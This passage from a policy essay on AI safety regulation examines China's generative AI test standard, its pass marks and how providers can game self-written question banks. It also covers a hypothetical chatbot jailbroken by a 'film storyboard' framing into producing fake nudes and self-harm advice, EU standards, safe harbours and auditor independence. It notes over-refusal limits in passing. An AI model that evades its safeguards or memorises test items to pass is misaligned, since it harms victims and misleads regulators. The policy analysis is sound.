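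A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), to use its formal title, keeps the same figures:

| What the provider tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none |
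| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Under the 2024 document, providers should also watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but the document sets no pass mark for any of these.

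The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot that refused every political question would fail. The limit on false refusals protects users from useless products, but it also pushes companies to build chatbots that discuss politics in an approved way.

These thresholds are not absolute. The "T" in the standard's number means that the standard is recommended, although officials use it when they handle filings. Only the 90% threshold is in the main text. The size of the question banks and the 95% and 5% thresholds are in an appendix "for reference", whereas the 2024 document stated all three rates as requirements. Even under that document, a provider that missed a threshold could explain why and either prove that another measure worked as well or describe how it would comply later.

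In 2024, TC260 told providers to act against users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The newer standard makes this rule vaguer by letting each provider choose and announce its own number.

The appendix requires providers to update all three question banks at least monthly and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords at least weekly. Providers must also reassess the model after important updates.

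By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing in China, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call a filed model had registered with local offices. Each must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number. The number of completed filings was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so 497 services completed filing in ten months. The tests have evidently not closed the market to new services, though the notice does not report how many applicants failed or gave up.

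Filing is also only one part of Chinese regulation. The law firm Han Kun's guide *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes rules that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and reached human-like interactive services in 2026. One human-like interactive service was among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October.

### What a Chinese pass proves

The 90% mark is an average over all 31 risks, so a product can fail completely on one and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions has to include only 50 on violence and pornography and 20 on the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. If a provider kept to those minimums, its image generator could produce a fake nude in response to all 70 and still score about 96.5%. The refusal test might not catch this either, because only 20 of its 500 questions have to concern violence and pornography. A model that answered all 20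 but refused the rest would score about 96%. A separate pass mark for each serious harm would fix this.

A more basic weakness is that the provider writes the questions. It can choose easy ones, or train the model on the same questions it will later use to test it. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. That is good engineering if the second test uses new questions, but if it reuses the old ones, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

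An industry has grown up around the test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, compares the agencies to test-preparation services. Their coaching may make a chatbot safer in general or only better at the test, and people can't tell which from the score alone.

Officials don't rely entirely on what companies submit. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said that a team from the regulator came to the office to carry out its audit. The company failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, consulted its peers and passed on the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". Inspections like this make cheating harder, but they also remove much of the certainty that a number is supposed to provide, because the company must meet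 the published mark and also satisfy an inspector whose expectations are unpublished.

The evidence on Chinese models is mostly about politics. Desmarais (2026), in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds*, reports on a *PNAS Nexus* study in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately. This behavior is consistent with what the rules require, but the finding cannot show that the test caused it, since Chinese companies were subject to censorship long before they made chatbots. It also provides no evidence that the models better protect suicidal teenagers.

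A model can stay below the 5% limit on false refusals and still refuse too many harmless questions close to a sensitive topic, as CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* points out.

An independent tester could avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same unseen questions. Researchers already make similar comparisons. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) applied one benchmark to two DeepSeek models and ten other Chinese models, covering five risk areas much like those in the national standard. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating models against the content rules themselves. A regulator that tested models this way would have to keep its questions secret and replace them often.

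CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the national standard, also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. China's decision to limit both kinds of error is still worth copying, but not its list of political offences or its practice of letting companies write their own tests.

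### One chatbot under five laws

Suppose a medium-sized company sells a general chatbot that can also make images. Six months after launch, users find that asking for a "film storyboard" gets past its safeguards, and the chatbot produces fake nudes of real people and detailed advice on self-harm. The company's next steps depend on how the law defines "sufficient" safeguards.

| Form of law | What the company must do | What a regulator can check | Who bears most of the uncertainty |
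|---|---|---|---|
| List of features | Install a prompt filter, an image classifier, an age check and a way to report abuse | Whether each feature is there | People harmed in ways the list does not cover |
| Pass mark | Reach the required scores before launch and after major updates | The scores, by repeating the test | People harmed by attacks the test leaves out |
| General standard | Find out what good safeguards are, adopt them and keep evidence | The evidence, case by case and with expert help | The company, and users if it blocks too much |
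| Developer's plan | Write a plan, publish it and follow it | Whether the company kept its promises | People exposed to risks the company chose to accept |
| Audit against a technical standard | Meet the standard and pay for the audit | The auditor's report and competence | The company until the standard exists, then people harmed by what it or the auditor misses |

Under the list of features, the storyboard trick may not affect whether the company complies. The company still has its filter and classifier, even though they no longer work well, and the legislature would have to amend the law to require better ones. A list of forbidden behaviour, such as New York's, adapts more easily because it applies to the output however the user obtained it, but a single failure might then break the law.

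Under a pass mark, the company can remain compliant, with no legal reason to fix the problem, until the regulator adds the storyboard trick to the test. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the company passed 970 of 1,000 questions. If the regulator adds 100 storyboard requests that all produce forbidden output, the score falls from 97% to about 88%, and the company fails. It then knows exactly how much it must improve.

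A general standard requires more of the company as soon as it learns of the trick, without any amendment to the law. If rivals have already found a fix, their fix becomes part of the state of the art. But the company has to judge whether fixing the problem within a week is fast enough, and whether it should stop making pictures of real people in the meantime. A large provider can pay for advice, while a small one may block far more than the law requires or withdraw the image tool. The regulator also has to pay experts to prove a breach, perhaps a year later.

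Better records would reduce the uncertainty for both companies and regulators. Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safeguard to distinguish what they have proved, what they have measured and what they only expect. For example, a company could state that it has proved that its account rules always suspend a user after five blocked requests, that its image filter stopped 99% of a given set of attacks in tests, and that it expects similar results in Portuguese but has not checked. A regulator could then ask why the company launched in Brazil without checking.

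When the law requires a plan, what the regulator can enforce depends on what the company wrote. The regulator can penalise a company that promised to fix serious weaknesses within 72 hours and hasn't done so by the fourth day, but it has little to enforce if the company promised to "review reports regularly". Coglianese and Lazer recognise this difficulty when they mention the ambiguity over what counts as good management. A law can reduce the ambiguity by requiring every plan to include a deadline for repairs, even if the company chooses the method.

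Audits are better at showing whether a company has a working process for fixing its filter than whether the filter works today. An auditor in January cannot catch a way around the filter that users discover in June, yet the certificate may remain valid until the following January. The auditor can then ask how quickly the company responded.

For this chatbot, the best law would probably combine a general duty with a minimum score. A small company could use the score to see where to start, and the regulator could use it to bring an easy case against the worst products. Passing would not prove that a company had done enough, so the company would still have to deal with the storyboard trick even before anyone updated the test to cover it.

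### Technical standards and Europe's delay

Lawmakers can also keep a word such as "adequate" in the law and let a technical standard explain it. Experts write the tests and procedures in a separate document, which they can revise without going back to the legislature. In Kaplow's terms, this turns a standard into something closer to a rule. (The terminology is unfortunate, because a technical standard is usually a set of detailed rules.)

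The EU has used this method since the 1980s for products such as toys and machinery. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and, if satisfied with it, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard". Authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it meets those requirements.

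In 2023 the Commission requested standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. According to Recital 2 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, this delay made compliance more burdensome than expected, as did member states' lateness in setting up their authorities and their systems for assessing products. A company that started early would have paid to interpret the vague text, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. Legislators therefore postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

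Some delay was predictable because the committees had to develop the science while they negotiated the text. A toy standard can specify how much force a part must withstand, but no equally settled test exists for whether an AI system is accurate enough to help choose employees.

Harmonised standards will not help the chatbot company much with fake nudes either. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, not to the list of forbidden practices, which includes the ban on fake nudes. The company will have to rely on the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

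Who writes these documents also matters. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft China's national standard. Such companies know which tests are practical, but also which ones their products would pass. Victims' groups can rarely afford to send someone to committee meetings for several years. Engineers should decide how to count fake nudes in a test, but an elected legislature, or a regulator that answers to it, should decide how many to tolerate, because that decision affects other people's dignity.

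### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows an approved standard. The European presumption is a weak version, since an authority can still show that the product breaks the law. Ohio has had a stronger version since 2018, which gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Some proposals for auditing frontier developers would offer them similar protection.

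Supporters of a safe harbour argue that a company should be able to find out in advance what it must do, and should get some legal protection for doing it. Certainty matters most to small companies, which one large judgment could bankrupt. A safe harbour may also encourage honest testing. Without one, a company's record of 50 successful jailbreaks could be used against it in court, so it has a reason not to look for them.

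But a safe harbour can lead companies to adopt a standard that costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a company expects to pay $5 million a year for the harm its chatbot causes. Following an approved standard would cost $2 million and prevent a fifth of that harm. Without a safe harbour, the company would save only $1 million in damages, so it would not follow the standard. If compliance brings complete immunity, the company saves all $5 million and adopts the standard. It then spends $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm, and the victims bear the remaining $4 million. If the standard prevented more than $2 million of harm, it would be worth adopting without immunity.

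This example assumes that courts always order the right compensation. If juries sometimes punish careful companies, a safe harbour removes a cost that has little to do with safety. But if most victims never sue, immunity gives companies only a weak reason to comply. Makers of undressing apps who already ignore lawsuits would not change anything to get it.

The most serious objection is that a safe harbour can freeze safety at the approved level. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that her suit conflicted with those rules and could not proceed. The effect was similar to a safe harbour for cars without airbags, although Congress had not set out to create one. A court that follows this approach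 cannot require a precaution before the industry has adopted it, as Judge Hand did with the tugboats' radios.

Freezing the standard would do more damage in AI than in cars, because new ways around AI safeguards appear much more often than new kinds of car crash. A sensible safe harbour would therefore expire after perhaps a year, and a company would lose it by ignoring a weakness it knew about. It could protect the company from fines and punitive damages but still leave it to compensate the people it hurt. The chatbot company would then have some protection for the first days of the storyboard trick, but none if it left users' reports unread for a month.

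### Who chooses the auditor

An audit requirement moves much of the cost of checking from the state to the company. Coglianese and Lazer note that private certifiers can help a regulator with few inspectors. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

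A law on AI audits could copy all three changes by having the regulator assign the auditor, collect the fees from developers and repeat a few tests itself. This would be a considerable improvement on most private AI audits now, in which the developer hires whoever it likes.

It would not work quite as well as in Gujarat, though. Few organisations can examine a frontier model. Many of their staff have worked for the developers or may want to, and a fixed fee does not stop them hoping for a better job. A law could make auditors wait before joining a company they have audited, but that might discourage the best people from becoming auditors. Auditors also need access that developers control, as METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. The law would have to give auditors a right to that access.

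The factories' auditors also had to report a number, and anyone who measured the same chimney could show that it was false. It is much harder to prove that an auditor lied in calling a chatbot's safeguards "adequate", because experts can honestly disagree about that. If the auditor has to report how many of 1,000 secret questions got past the filter, the regulator can run the same questions and compare the results.
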